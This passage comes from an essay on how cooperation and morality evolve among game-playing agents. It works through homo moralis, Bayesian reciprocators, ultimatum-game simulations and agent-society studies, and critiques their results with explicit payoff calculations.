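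The program's owner still faces the temptation, though. A company could show its customers an honest bargaining program and replace it just before an unusually valuable sale. Publishing the code wouldn't be enough, because customers would also have to know that the company was running that code and couldn't override it. Some systems that learn from data would be hard to understand even if their makers published everything.

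Copies of one program raise a related puzzle. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact replica, both will presumably make the same move, so the only possible results are 3 points each and 1 point each. Let $m$ be the probability that the other player's move matches the agent's own. Judged by what each move would indicate about the other player, cooperating is worth $3m$ and defecting is worth

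$$5(1-m) + m = 5 - 4m$$

Cooperating is the better choice when $m$ is above 5/7, about 71%. On this reasoning, a self-interested agent should cooperate with something enough like itself, even without any constraint.

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation because one player's move has no effect on the other's, so defecting earns more whatever the replica does. Newcomb's problem raises essentially the same disagreement. In it, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Philosophers remain divided about both cases, so a designer can't assume that rational copies of a program will cooperate with each other.

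### Recognising partners by their conduct

Gauthier puts recognition into his formula as two fixed probabilities, and Danielson gets it by letting programs read one another. Most real agents have to infer what a partner is like from its behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues built an agent that does this in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to infer other people's beliefs and motives.

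They call the agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility is

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j\,B_{ij}(U = U_i)$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of another player $j$, and $B_{ij}(U = U_i)$ is how strongly it believes that $j$ has the same utility function as itself. It values a player it is sure about as much as itself, and it gives no weight to one that it is sure is different.

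Suppose Bob can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. If he is a Reciprocator, he does so when $3B$ is greater than 1, where $B$ is the probability he assigns to Alice also being a Reciprocator. He starts with $B$ at 50%, above the one-in-three threshold, so he gives. He divides the other 50% of his belief between Selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally.

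Bob then revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the types that were likely to act as Alice did. Suppose players make the wrong move one time in twenty. If Alice keeps her points on her first turn, after Bob was generous, his belief that she is like him falls from 50% to about 9%, and he stops giving. If she gives, his belief rises to about 66%.

The same act can mean something else in another context. If Bob has just kept his own points by mistake, a Reciprocator in Alice's place would think him selfish and keep hers too. So when Alice keeps her points, Bob can't tell whether she is selfish or is responding to him. To interpret her choice, he has to consider what she believes about him, which could lead to the same endless regress that arose with Danielson's programs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each pair of players work out each other's beliefs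 from the events both have observed, without nesting one model of a mind inside another.

The agent was tested in a stream of games in which no two decisions were alike. Each game had two or three players. The options for transferring points varied, but doing nothing was always one of them. The moves had no labels such as "cooperate", so simple strategies written for the prisoner's dilemma couldn't play. Evolution worked by imitation. At each step, one of ten players chose a player to copy, usually one with high earnings, or very occasionally switched to a random type.

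When each pair played only one or two games, the Selfish type did best. With three or more games, the Reciprocator was the most common type. With nine games, it outcompeted the Selfish type as long as fewer than about 30% of moves were errors. More errors made it harder for players to learn each other's types, so they needed more games.

The Reciprocator could also succeed when no two players met more than once, if enough interactions were visible to everyone. This is indirect reciprocity, which means rewarding an agent or refusing to cooperate with it because of how it treated a third party. Cooperation survived even when more than 20% of moves were mistakes, but the Selfish type won once the error rate in what players saw reached 7.5%. This was probably because players with different information still believed they shared the same record, so they misjudged why others were refusing to cooperate.

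Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas with 100 players to include the established strategies. These included tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that turned out well and changes one that didn't. Other strategies were designed to extort points from cooperative opponents. Cooperation among the simple strategies broke down when errors exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still came out ahead at two to three times that rate. The Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested.

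These results support Gauthier's general idea under more realistic conditions, since agents could be recognised as cooperators only through their conduct. Like his condition on $p$ and $q$, the thresholds specify when constraint is advantageous. With very few meetings or very unreliable information, an agent can't tell cooperators from cheats, and constraint is no longer advantageous. A seller who meets each customer once and leaves no public record is in that situation.

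The Reciprocator also shares a fault with Danielson's agent. It values only those it believes are like itself, and an Altruistic player is not. It learns this slowly when the two play in private, because both start by cooperating, but quickly when everyone can watch, because it sees the altruist helping known Selfish players. The more certain it becomes, the less it will give up to help the altruist, however kindly the altruist treats it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a parochial cooperator, and a designer who shares Gauthier's dislike of the moral monster should dislike this parochialism too.

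The choice of competitors also matters. The Reciprocator's initial beliefs cover the types in the tournament, whereas an agent dealing with strangers will meet types those beliefs leave out. The Selfish player picks whatever gives it the highest payoff in the current game and never cooperates to build trust that it could exploit later. The simple strategies can't plan a betrayal either, because they respond only to the previous round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that an agent can't fake the conduct of a conditional cooperator without adopting its values. That is true if the agent must keep up the act for ever, but an agent planning to cheat needs to cooperate only until the stakes are high enough.

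## Which preferences natural selection favours

A tournament can reward only the strategies entered in it. Economists who study the evolution of preferences try to avoid this limit by letting agents want almost anything, including money, fairness, revenge or the good of strangers, and working out which preferences would survive competition.

### From preferences to offspring

The method, which the economists Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, has four steps.

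1. Every agent in a large population has a type, which is a utility function that ranks the possible results of a game.
2. Agents meet in pairs, and each makes the move that its own utility function ranks highest, given what it expects the other to do.
3. The moves produce material payoffs, such as food or money. These can differ from utility. A proud responder who refuses one dollar in the ultimatum game does what he prefers and goes home a dollar poorer.
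4. Types with higher average material payoffs leave more descendants or attract more imitators, so their share of the population grows.

Natural selection acts on preferences only through their material results. If one agent gives out of kindness and another for show, but both always give the same amount, selection will not favour one over the other.

To test whether a type is evolutionarily stable, a theorist imagines a population made up almost entirely of that type and adds a few newcomers of another. The type is stable if it earns more than the newcomers whenever they are rare enough. This shows that the population would resist change once most of its members were of that type, but not that it would ever reach that state.

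### Hidden and visible preferences

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses were unlikely to survive for long unless they behaved roughly as if they were maximizing their returns. Alger and Weibull (2016) write in *Morality* that a similar claim holds for individuals if the population is very large, agents don't know each other's preferences, and every encounter is equally likely. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* that self-interested preferences can resist small groups of newcomers in essentially any standard environment when preferences are hidden, but can become unstable when preferences are visible.

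The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether others can see a player's preferences. Suppose one responder refuses any offer below four of the ten dollars, while nearly everyone else accepts anything. If proposers can't see her preference, they offer her a cent, she refuses, and she gets nothing. If they can see it, a self-interested proposer offers her four dollars, because keeping six is better than getting nothing, and she earns far more than a self-interested responder would.

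*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares what happens when players can see each other's preferences with what happens when they can't. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own move. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual defection when both players would have earned more by cooperating.

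When preferences are hidden, a rare cooperator among defectors in the prisoner's dilemma earns 0 points while the defectors earn 1, so it dies out. If preferences are visible, newcomers like Gauthier's constrained maximizers can spread, because they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else.

Preferences can also be partly visible. Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient outcome can become unstable even if agents very rarely see each other's preferences, provided that they see them fully when they do. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if each clue to an agent's preferences reveals almost nothing, every strict equilibrium remains stable however often agents receive clues. An equilibrium is strict if any player who alone changed their move would do worse. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, so frequent vague clues can't make it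 unstable, although rare full views of preferences can.

### Homo moralis

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) keeps the large population and the hidden preferences but drops the assumption that every encounter is equally likely. People meet relatives, neighbours and colleagues more often than strangers, and the people they meet often learned their values from the same parents or teachers as they did. Assortment is the degree to which agents of one type meet their own type more often than they would by chance. For a very rare type, it is the probability of meeting another agent of that type.

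Suppose children take their values from either parent with equal probability. If a girl holds a rare new value, she almost certainly got it from a parent whose spouse doesn't hold it. Her brother then has an even chance of holding it too, so assortment between siblings is 1/2. Alger and Weibull also consider graduates who form business partnerships. If a teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and graduates choose a classmate as their partner half the time, assortment is $\frac{39}{99} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or about 0.2.

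Let $\pi(x,y)$ be an agent's material payoff when it plays $x$ and the other plays $y$. The utility of *homo moralis* is

$$U_k(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

In Alger and Weibull's model, an agent gives weight to both its actual payoff and the payoff it would get if the other agent acted as it does. They call the weight $k$ on the second payoff the degree of morality. At $k = 0$ the agent is *homo economicus*, and at $k = 1$ it always does what would give it the highest payoff if both agents did the same, regardless of what the other will do.

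Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment. To see why, consider a rare newcomer who plays $x$ in a population that plays $y$. With assortment $\sigma$, it meets another newcomer with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y) + \sigma\,\pi(x,x)$$

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with $k = \sigma$. Residents with that degree of morality do what would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best earn as much as they do by copying them. Alger and Weibull also prove that if a resident type always settles on one way of behaving, and *homo moralis* with $k = \sigma$ wouldn't behave that way, some newcomer can displace the residents.

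The proof allows almost any preferences, but it assumes that agents can't choose their partners or pretend to be another type. People do both.

### The prisoner's dilemma again

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the utilities of *homo moralis* are as follows.

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3$ | $3k$ |
| Defect | $5 - 4k$ | $1$ |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator if $3 \ge 5 - 4k$, so $k$ must be at least 1/2. It cooperates with a defector if $3k \ge 1$, so $k$ must be at least 1/3.

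When $k$ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the opposite of what most people would do. The moral reason to cooperate is equally strong in both cases, but the selfish reason to defect is not. The agent would get 2 points more if both players cooperated than if both defected, so the moral part always adds $2k$ in favour of cooperating. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and the agent weights these gains by $1-k$. An agent with $k = 0.4$ therefore defects against a cooperator (1.2 against 0.8) and cooperates with a defector (0.6 against 0.8). *Homo moralis* doesn't reciprocate in this game, because the other player's move affects only how much the agent gives up by cooperating.

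Two agents of this kind are in effect playing Chicken, like the farmers who share a dike.

The same thresholds appear if agents have no preferences and each always cooperates or always defects. Rare cooperators among defectors earn $3\sigma$ points on average, which is more than the defectors' 1 point when assortment $\sigma$ is above 1/3. Rare defectors among cooperators earn $5 - 4\sigma$ on average, which is more than the cooperators' 3 points when assortment is below 1/2. Between these values each type can invade the other, so they coexist. With assortment of 0.4, for example, the population settles at one third cooperators, and both types earn 1.8 points on average.

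The range of mixed behaviour widens if agents can randomize. Alger and Weibull work through an example in which every payoff is 2 points higher, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. Agents with $k$ up to 1/4 always defect, and those with $k$ of at least 2/3 always cooperate. In between, they cooperate with probability $(4k-1)/(1+k)$, which is two thirds when $k$ is 1/2. Agents cooperate occasionally at a fairly low $k$ because the first switch from mutual defection adds the most to the pair's total, raising it from 2 points to 5, while the second raises it only to 6.

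In this game, *homo moralis* behaves exactly like *homo economicus* unless $k$ exceeds 1/4, so assortment of 0.2 would not stop the business partners from cheating each other. In other games, such as a public goods game in which players can contribute a little more or less, any positive assortment can be enough to displace self-interest.

### Moral, but towards whom?

A moderate $k$ produces some familiar human behaviour, such as giving part of one's wealth to someone poorer. In an earlier, longer version of *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), one person has 11 units of wealth and the other has 1, and each extra unit matters less the more a person has. Under particular assumptions about how much less, the richer person gives nothing at $k = 0$, 1.4 units at $k = 0.25$ and 3 units at $k = 0.5$. At $k = 1$ the two end up with equal wealth. The reason for giving is closer to insurance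 than to pity, because chance decides who is rich and a rule that the rich help the poor would benefit both people on average.

*Homo moralis* also differs from an altruist, who gives some weight to other people's payoffs. In a very large group, one person's contribution to a public good makes almost no difference, so an altruist has little reason to contribute. *Homo moralis* still contributes because it considers what would happen if others did the same.

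But an altruist can be a better partner than a fully moral person. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested an example that works roughly like two people sharing a car. One must drive and the other navigate. The driver gets 2 points and the navigator 1, but if both choose the same role they get nothing. In a country where everyone insists on driving, an altruistic visitor would navigate, and so would a selfish one. A fully moral visitor would toss a coin, because that is the best rule if both people follow it. Half the time, both would then try to drive and get nothing. The locals would therefore rather meet the selfish visitor, *homo economicus*, than the fully moral one.

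A more serious problem is that selection can favour a different $k$ for each kind of relationship. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be highly moral within the family and quite selfish in the market. If people can see which group a stranger belongs to, the stable $k$ is positive towards their own group and zero towards others. In the business school example, graduates who recognised each other's schools would have a $k$ of about 0.39 towards former classmates and zero towards everyone else. An impartial agent would reject this as favouritism towards one's own group, even though the same process produced the cooperation that designers might want to copy.

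### Fair offers and costly punishment in simulations

Two simulations examine particular human tendencies more directly. Both give agents fixed patterns of behaviour rather than preferences.

In *Rational Constraints and the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, Tomlin (2015) gave each agent 22 numbers. Eleven set its probability of offering 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the money, and the other eleven set its probability of accepting each offer. Agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings, with occasional random changes. Tomlin ran 1,000 populations for 500,000 generations under each set of conditions.

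In one version, the eleven acceptance probabilities could change independently, and the most common offer became 10%, the smallest offer above zero. In the other, an agent had to be at least as likely to accept a larger offer as a smaller one, and the most common offer rose to 30%, or 40% at some population sizes. Even populations that began by offering and accepting 10% moved to 30%. People most often offer 40% to 50%.

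The rule doesn't mention fairness, and following it seems sensible even for a selfish agent. It works by changing what proposers can expect to earn. When acceptance probabilities are random but must rise with the offer, responders accept about a sixth of 10% offers and about half of even splits. A proposer can then expect about 15% of the money from a 10% offer and 25% from an even split. Once proposers stop making low offers, responders lose very little by being unwilling to accept them, so selection does little to remove that unwillingness.

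This result is a good reason to doubt that human fairness in the ultimatum game must come from a separate taste for equality. It is weaker evidence that fairness is rational in general, because it depends on how random changes affect the agents' behaviour. In Tomlin's program, a change to one acceptance probability could also change the probabilities for larger offers. Even without selection, the ordering rule made agents refuse most low offers, while agents without the rule accepted about half.

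*Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) studies punishment in a public goods game with four types of agents.

| | Doesn't punish | Pays to punish defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Cooperator | Moralist |
| Doesn't contribute | Defector | Immoralist |

Moralists are at a disadvantage because punishing defectors reduces their own payoff, while cooperators benefit from the punishment without carrying it out. If everyone interacts with a representative sample of the population, cooperators displace moralists, and defectors then displace the cooperators, who no longer have moralists to protect them.

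The result can change when agents interact only with their neighbours. Helbing and colleagues placed equal numbers of the four types on a square grid and let agents imitate neighbours who earned more. In one run, defectors soon took over most of the grid. After 100 rounds, cooperators and moralists had formed separate clusters, and cooperators were the most common type. Defectors lay between the clusters, so cooperators and moralists hardly competed directly. Moralists did better than cooperators at their borders with defectors and moved into the areas that cooperators lost. Eventually the cooperators disappeared, leaving a large majority of moralists and a few defectors.

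Defectors eliminated moralists and every other type when the fine was small compared with what punishers lost by imposing it and cooperation produced little extra value. In a small range of conditions where punishers lost little, moralists survived alongside immoralists, who cheated while punishing other cheats. After 12,000 rounds of one such run, only these two types remained. An engineer who copied the surviving behaviour could therefore reproduce the immoralists' hypocrisy as well as the punishment.

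### Morality as one more preference

All of this assumes that evolution can explain morality by explaining what agents want or do. Hodgson (2013), in *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, objects that morality is not just another preference. When people judge that murder is wrong, they mean that it is wrong for anyone in the same circumstances, whether that person likes it or not, rather than that their own dislike of it outweighs the benefits. Most people would not murder even where it went unpunished. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Joyce, Hodgson adds that moral judgements involve guilt and ideas of justice, which an agent that only weighs payoffs lacks.

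Under the formula for *homo moralis*, an agent with $k = 0.4$ will cheat a cooperating partner if the reward is large enough. Cooperating has a utility of 3. If cheating earns 4 points, defecting has a utility of 2.8, so the agent cooperates. If cheating earns 5 points, defecting has a utility of 3.4, so the agent cheats. The switch happens at about 4.3 points. Some people would also cheat for a large enough bribe, but they don't usually think that the bribe makes cheating right.

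Setting $k$ to 1 removes the price but solves only part of the problem. Suppose two sellers' pricing agents would both earn more by keeping prices high, but each could gain by undercutting the other. Their choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means price-fixing. A fully moral *homo moralis* would fix prices, because the formula includes only what it would earn if the other seller did the same, not the effect on customers. A principled agent would also have to ask whether it could accept the policy if it were a customer.

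Hodgson's objection is less damaging to *homo moralis* than to altruism. He cites the economist Viktor Vanberg's distinction between caring about outcomes and caring about acting on ethical rules. *Homo moralis* gives weight to its own way of acting even when its contribution makes no difference, so it has something like a concern for acting on ethical rules. That may be enough in many situations for a designer who only needs a program to behave well, but not if the program has to refuse bribes, consider people outside the transaction or explain why someone else's conduct is wrong.

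### Agents that people can inspect or copy

People may be able to read a program's utility function, although they can't read one another's. If others can inspect an agent's type, the results for visible preferences apply, and agents that cooperate only with their own kind can invade a population of cheats. Given the results of Dekel and colleagues and of Pardo, an occasional complete inspection could help more than a permanent but vague label such as "ethical AI".

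Visible preferences don't guarantee fairness, though. A bargaining program that visibly refuses anything below nine of the ten dollars will get nine from a self-interested proposer. The players still share the whole ten dollars, so the outcome is just as efficient as an even split.

Assortment among copies of a program is positive only when the copies meet each other more often than rivals meet them, as when one company's robots mostly work in the same warehouse. If encounters are random, assortment is zero even if the program makes up 60% of the market, because rivals meet the copies as often as the copies meet each other.

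Suppose the company's agents make up 60% of the market, agents meet at random, and every rival defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, average earnings depend on the company's rule as follows.

| The company's agents | Company's average | Rivals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always cooperate | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Cooperate only with copies | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A company that cares only about its own earnings would rather have its agents always cooperate than always defect. But its rivals would then earn nearly twice as much, so if buyers choose whichever program earns more, the cooperative one will lose its market share. The company avoids this if its agents can recognise copies of themselves. But if the agents rely on an identifier that rivals can forge, the rivals will use it to get cooperation while defecting, and average earnings will return to 1.8 for the company and 3.4 for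 the rivals.

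## Simulations of human-like agents against rational agents

Economists defined *Homo moralis* and its competitors, and real people may not closely resemble any of these types. Some computer scientists instead build agents whose choices match recorded human behaviour, or a theory of human moral feeling, and have them play against agents that follow simpler and supposedly more rational rules.

### Altruists and egoists, watched and unwatched

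Ruvinsky and Huhns (2008), in *Simulating Human Behaviors in Agent Societies*, based their human-like agents on an experiment by the sociologists Simpson and Willer (2008), described in *Altruism and Indirect Reciprocity*. Simpson and Willer classified participants in advance as altruists or egoists, then had them play the dictator game either in private or in public, where a good reputation might bring a reward later. Ruvinsky and Huhns report the average gifts as follows.

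| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 40% | 51% |
| Egoists | 22% | 46% |

Egoists gave more than twice as much when others could see them, while altruists changed much less.

Simpson and Willer also studied indirect reciprocity. A new participant learned what share a dictator had given away, and whether the gift was public, and then decided how much to give the dictator. Altruists matched a private gift in full but only 90% of a public one. Egoists matched 86% of a private gift and 64% of a public one. People seem to suspect that public generosity is partly for show.

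Ruvinsky and Huhns made four human-like agents, one for each combination of character and setting. Each draws its gifts at random, with roughly these averages. They took the three opponents, which they describe as purely rational, from work by the computer scientist Sandip Sen. A philanthropic agent always gives half. A selfish agent accepts gifts and never makes any. A reciprocative agent tracks what it owes and gives accordingly, but it occasionally gives to an agent it owes nothing, to encourage an exchange.

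In Ruvinsky and Huhns's dictator game, one agent divides 8 units with the other, and then they swap roles. In the indirect reciprocity game, one agent states what share it would give as a dictator, without handing anything over. The other agent then decides how much of its own money to give in return, and they swap again. The score is the difference in how fast the two agents accumulate wealth. Ruvinsky and Huhns expected the human-like agents to do worse than the rational ones.

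### Who got richer

In the dictator game, all four human-like agents gained far less per round than the selfish agent and slightly less than the reciprocative one. Three of them gained more than the philanthropic agent, and the fourth, the public altruist, gained almost the same as it did.

| Dictator game | Against philanthropic | Against selfish | Against reciprocative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, private | +1.24 | −6.61 | −0.39 |
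| Altruist, public | −0.09 | −8.01 | −0.73 |
| Egoist, private | +3.85 | −4.19 | −0.09 |
| Egoist, public | +1.13 | −6.91 | −0.43 |

Over 500 rounds, a private altruist would fall about 3,300 units behind a selfish agent. The philanthropic agent lost to the selfish agent by 7.99 units a round, more than most human-like agents did. The reciprocative agent lost by only 0.71 units a round, because it stopped giving much to an opponent that gave nothing back.

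Indirect reciprocity removed the selfish agent's advantage over the human-like agents.

| Indirect reciprocity game | Against philanthropic | Against selfish | Against reciprocative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, private | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Altruist, public | +0.80 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Egoist, private | +1.11 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Egoist, public | +2.87 | 0 | +0.11 |

A human-like agent gives back a fraction of what its partner gave someone else, so it gives nothing to a selfish agent. The philanthropic agent, which gives half to everyone, again lost 7.99 units a round to the selfish one. But the human-like agent did not punish the selfish agent, which kept its own money and finished level with it. If the two played both games equally often, the selfish agent would still be ahead by its whole lead from the dictator game.

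The public egoist never fell behind any opponent in the indirect reciprocity game. It announced a generous gift, which cost it nothing because no money changed hands at that stage, and it gave back less than the other human-like types.

### Results that follow from the inputs

The dictator-game results hardly needed a simulation. Suppose one agent gives a share $g$ of its 8 units and its opponent gives a share $h$. After both have been dictator, the first agent has $8(1-g)+8h$ and the second has $8(1-h)+8g$. The first therefore leads by

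$$16(h-g)$$

A private altruist gives 40% and a selfish agent gives nothing, so the altruist should fall behind by 6.4 units a round, close to the reported 6.61. The same calculation gives 8.16 for the public altruist, against a reported 8.01. The fit is worse for the private egoist, with 3.52 predicted and 4.19 reported, but most of that discrepancy disappears if the simulated egoists gave about 26% instead of 22%. Working backwards from the selfish column suggests that the four human-like agents gave 41%, 50%, 26% and 43%. Those four numbers reproduce all the dictator-game results among human-like and philanthropic agents to within about 0.2 units.

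Anyone with Simpson and Willer's averages could therefore have predicted most of the ranking by hand. Only the reciprocative agent's results depend on what its opponent did during play.

The same formula fits the philanthropic agent's results in the indirect reciprocity game. It gives leads of 0, 0.80, 1.12 and 2.88 for the four human-like agents, which almost exactly match the reported values. These values are consistent with a stake of 8 units, although Ruvinsky and Huhns give the stake as 9.

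The simulation also seems to have applied the human data to this game incorrectly. In the experiment, the size of the discount depended on whether the *dictator* had given in public. When a public altruist that gives 50% plays a private egoist that gives 26%, the altruist should match the egoist's private gift in full, which is 26%, and the egoist should match 64% of the altruist's public gift, which is 32%. The altruist would then lead by about 1 unit a round, but the reported lead is about 3.2. The formula gives 3.1 if each agent instead used the discount attached to its own label, 90% for the public altruist and 86% for the private egoist. Most other pairings of a public agent with a private one fit the same pattern. So the simulated agents probably didn't discount others' public generosity the way people do.

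A larger limitation is that the two agents in these games share 16 units a round whatever they do, so giving creates no wealth. Two altruists average 8 units each, and so do two selfish agents, so a society of either type would be equally rich. Ruvinsky and Huhns conclude that generous inclinations help both sides prosper when the opponent is considerate too. The scores can't support this, because they measure only how a fixed sum was divided. The number of agents of each type also doesn't depend on how well that type scores, so the results don't show which type would survive.

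Calling all three opponents rational also makes it unclear what the study compares. The selfish agent is a fair model of self-interested rationality in a single dictator game. The philanthropic agent is harder to classify, because an impartial agent might give half to someone as well off as itself but wouldn't keep giving half to a selfish opponent that was already thousands of units richer. The reciprocative agent resembles the conditional cooperators in public goods experiments, so it is arguably more human than some of the human-like agents, whose dictator gifts don't depend on their opponent's past behaviour.

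In a longer draft of *Simulating Human Behaviors in Agent Societies*, Ruvinsky and Huhns attribute these gifts to a fear of social consequences and describe the refusal to reward selfish agents as a kind of lesson. The human participants may have had such a fear, but the simulated agents only draw numbers from a distribution, and the selfish agent has no way to learn from the refusal.

### How human the human-like agents are

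Ruvinsky and Huhns consider their agents accurate because the agents' average gifts came close to the averages in the experiment. But they chose the distributions to produce those averages, so the match mainly confirms that the program worked. A stricter test would check whether the agents also match behaviour that their designers did not build in.

*The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) came closer to such a test with the ultimatum game. It used 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier studies, where a demand is how much of 1,000 the proposer wants to keep. It compared people's first-round behaviour with that of several kinds of agent.

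The learning *homo economicus* starts with no preference among its options and becomes more likely to repeat a choice the more money that choice has earned. The value-based agent weighs wealth against fairness, with weights that differ between agents. Accepting an offer of 200 satisfies its value of wealth to a degree of 0.2 and its value of fairness to 0.4, since fairness peaks at an even split. Refusing counts as perfectly fair but brings no wealth. The norm-following agent acts on its estimate of what others expect. As a responder, it accepts any demand up to the average it has seen. As a proposer, it aims for the midpoint between the lowest demand that others have refused and the highest they have accepted.

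| | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Learning *homo economicus* | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm-following agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

*Homo economicus* learned to make human-like demands only because responders often refused higher ones. It couldn't explain why people demand so little when responders accept four out of five demands.

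The value-based agents fit very well, but Mercuur and colleagues had tuned them to fit. They tried about 80,000 combinations of two settings, the average and the spread of the weights on the two values, and kept the combination that came closest to the human demand and acceptance rate. Matching two numbers by adjusting two settings is only weak evidence that people decide this way. In the best combination, the average agent cared more about fairness than about wealth, which may or may not be true of the participants.

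Play over ten rounds was harder for the models to reproduce. People's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. The value-based agents can't reproduce these changes because they never change their behaviour. Norm-following proposers, when started from people's first-round behaviour, tracked the rise in demands closely. But after the first round, norm-following responders began refusing about half of all demands, because each had seen only one demand and about half of the new ones exceeded it. *Homo economicus* matched neither people's average demand nor their average acceptance rate, though at some settings its acceptance rate rose and fell somewhat like theirs. A mixture of value-based and norm-following agents fell within the range of human behaviour more often than the other models, but it couldn't reproduce how human responders learn.

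This also matters for the dictator-game agents, which use averages from people who made isolated choices. The simulation has them repeat those choices for hundreds of rounds against an opponent that never gives anything, which few people would do. Their enormous losses to selfish agents are therefore better evidence about agents that can't learn than about human generosity.

### Altruists in groups

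*Agents with Moral Sentiments in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Exercise* (Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell, 1997) starts from a theory rather than data. The science writer Matt Ridley argued that feelings such as generosity and guilt make people give up immediate gains, which earns them others' trust and serves them better in the long run. In this view, people who always take the immediate gain are "rational fools".

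In the simulation, 12 agents belonged to three groups of four. One group contained only altruists, one contained only egoists, and one had two of each. The program paired agents at random from the whole society to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player gave up 1 point to enter a game. An agent that ran out of points sat out a turn and received a point so that it could play again.

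Egoists always defected. Altruists played tit-for-tat with outsiders. Within their own group, they cooperated even with known defectors, unless they were poor and the other agent was wealthy. This exception let an altruist recover at the expense of a richer member of its group.

In averages over 50 runs, the all-egoist group led briefly and then stopped gaining points. The all-altruist group finished with the most points, and the mixed group finished in between. Bazzan and colleagues conclude that being good is beneficial.

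The egoists' line is flat because of the entry fee. Two defectors each get 1 point, which only covers the 1-point fee, so they gain nothing from each other. An egoist gains 4 points after the fee when it first exploits an altruist from another group, but that altruist then retaliates. If altruists remember each opponent separately, an egoist in the all-egoist group can exploit each of the society's six altruists once, for 24 points in total, and then earns nothing more. Two altruists, by contrast, gain 2 points each every time they meet.

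Within the mixed group, however, the egoists did better than the altruists, because the altruists kept cooperating out of loyalty to the group. Bazzan and colleagues had not expected this. The smaller the share of egoists in a mixed group, the better each egoist did. If agents had copied the most successful member of their own group, the altruists in the mixed group would have become egoists, whereas copying the most successful agent anywhere would have meant copying members of the all-altruist group. The simulation included no copying, so its results don't show which would happen.

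A self-interested agent also wouldn't defect all the time in this society. Against an outsider who plays tit-for-tat, defecting gains 4 points after the fee at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, while cooperating gains 2 points at every meeting. The totals are equal after two meetings, and cooperating earns more from the third. A true *homo economicus* that expected many meetings would therefore cooperate with altruistic outsiders. Because the altruists in its own group would mostly forgive it, it would defect against them, at least until doing so made them poor. This behaviour is less attractive than Ridley's theory suggests, but it would earn more than the egoists did.

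Bordini, Bazzan and colleagues (2000) put the result more cautiously after further simulations in *Moral Sentiments in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Multi-Agent Systems*. Generous agents helped their groups "without compromising too much their individual performance", so they may have lost something themselves. The benefit also came from favouring one's own group, which an impartial agent would find hard to accept.

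### Societies where agents die and reproduce

*Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies* (Spronck and Berendsen, 2009) simulates agents on a grid of 900 cells with scattered food. An agent loses 10 units of health every round and dies when it has none left, or after 100 rounds. Two agents that are old and healthy enough can have a child, which receives a quarter of each parent's health and a mixture of their rules, with occasional random changes.

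The rules have the form "if the closest agent is younger than 10 and my health is below 20, then steal". Agents can forage for up to 20 units of food, steal 25 units from a neighbour, give a quarter of their health to another agent, or wander. No type of agent is labelled rational or human-like at the start. Rules that help agents survive and reproduce become common.

Spronck and Berendsen ran each design for 20,000 rounds and counted what adult agents did in the last 5,000. The table gives averages over 20 runs or, for weak children, over the 20 surviving societies.

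| Design | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, with an instinct to feed them | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, stealing impossible | none | 15.5% |
| Memory of how others treated the agent | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation that rises and falls with conduct | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Permanent good reputation after one gift | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| Permanent bad reputation after one theft | 20.0% | 0.2% |

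In the basic design, theft brought in more than food could and did the thief no harm later. Nearly half of all actions were thefts. More food in the environment led to more stealing and didn't lead to sharing.

The highest rate of sharing came from parents feeding their children. Children started with 40 units of health, lost 10 a round like everyone else, and could eat only 3 units a round for their first five rounds, so they could hardly survive without help. When Spronck and Berendsen first added such children, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. They then gave parents an instinct to feed their children, which kept the societies alive but removed the pressure to evolve rules for sharing. Finally, they removed both the instinct and the option of stealing and began with 900 agents instead of 200, and 20 of 2,000 societies survived.

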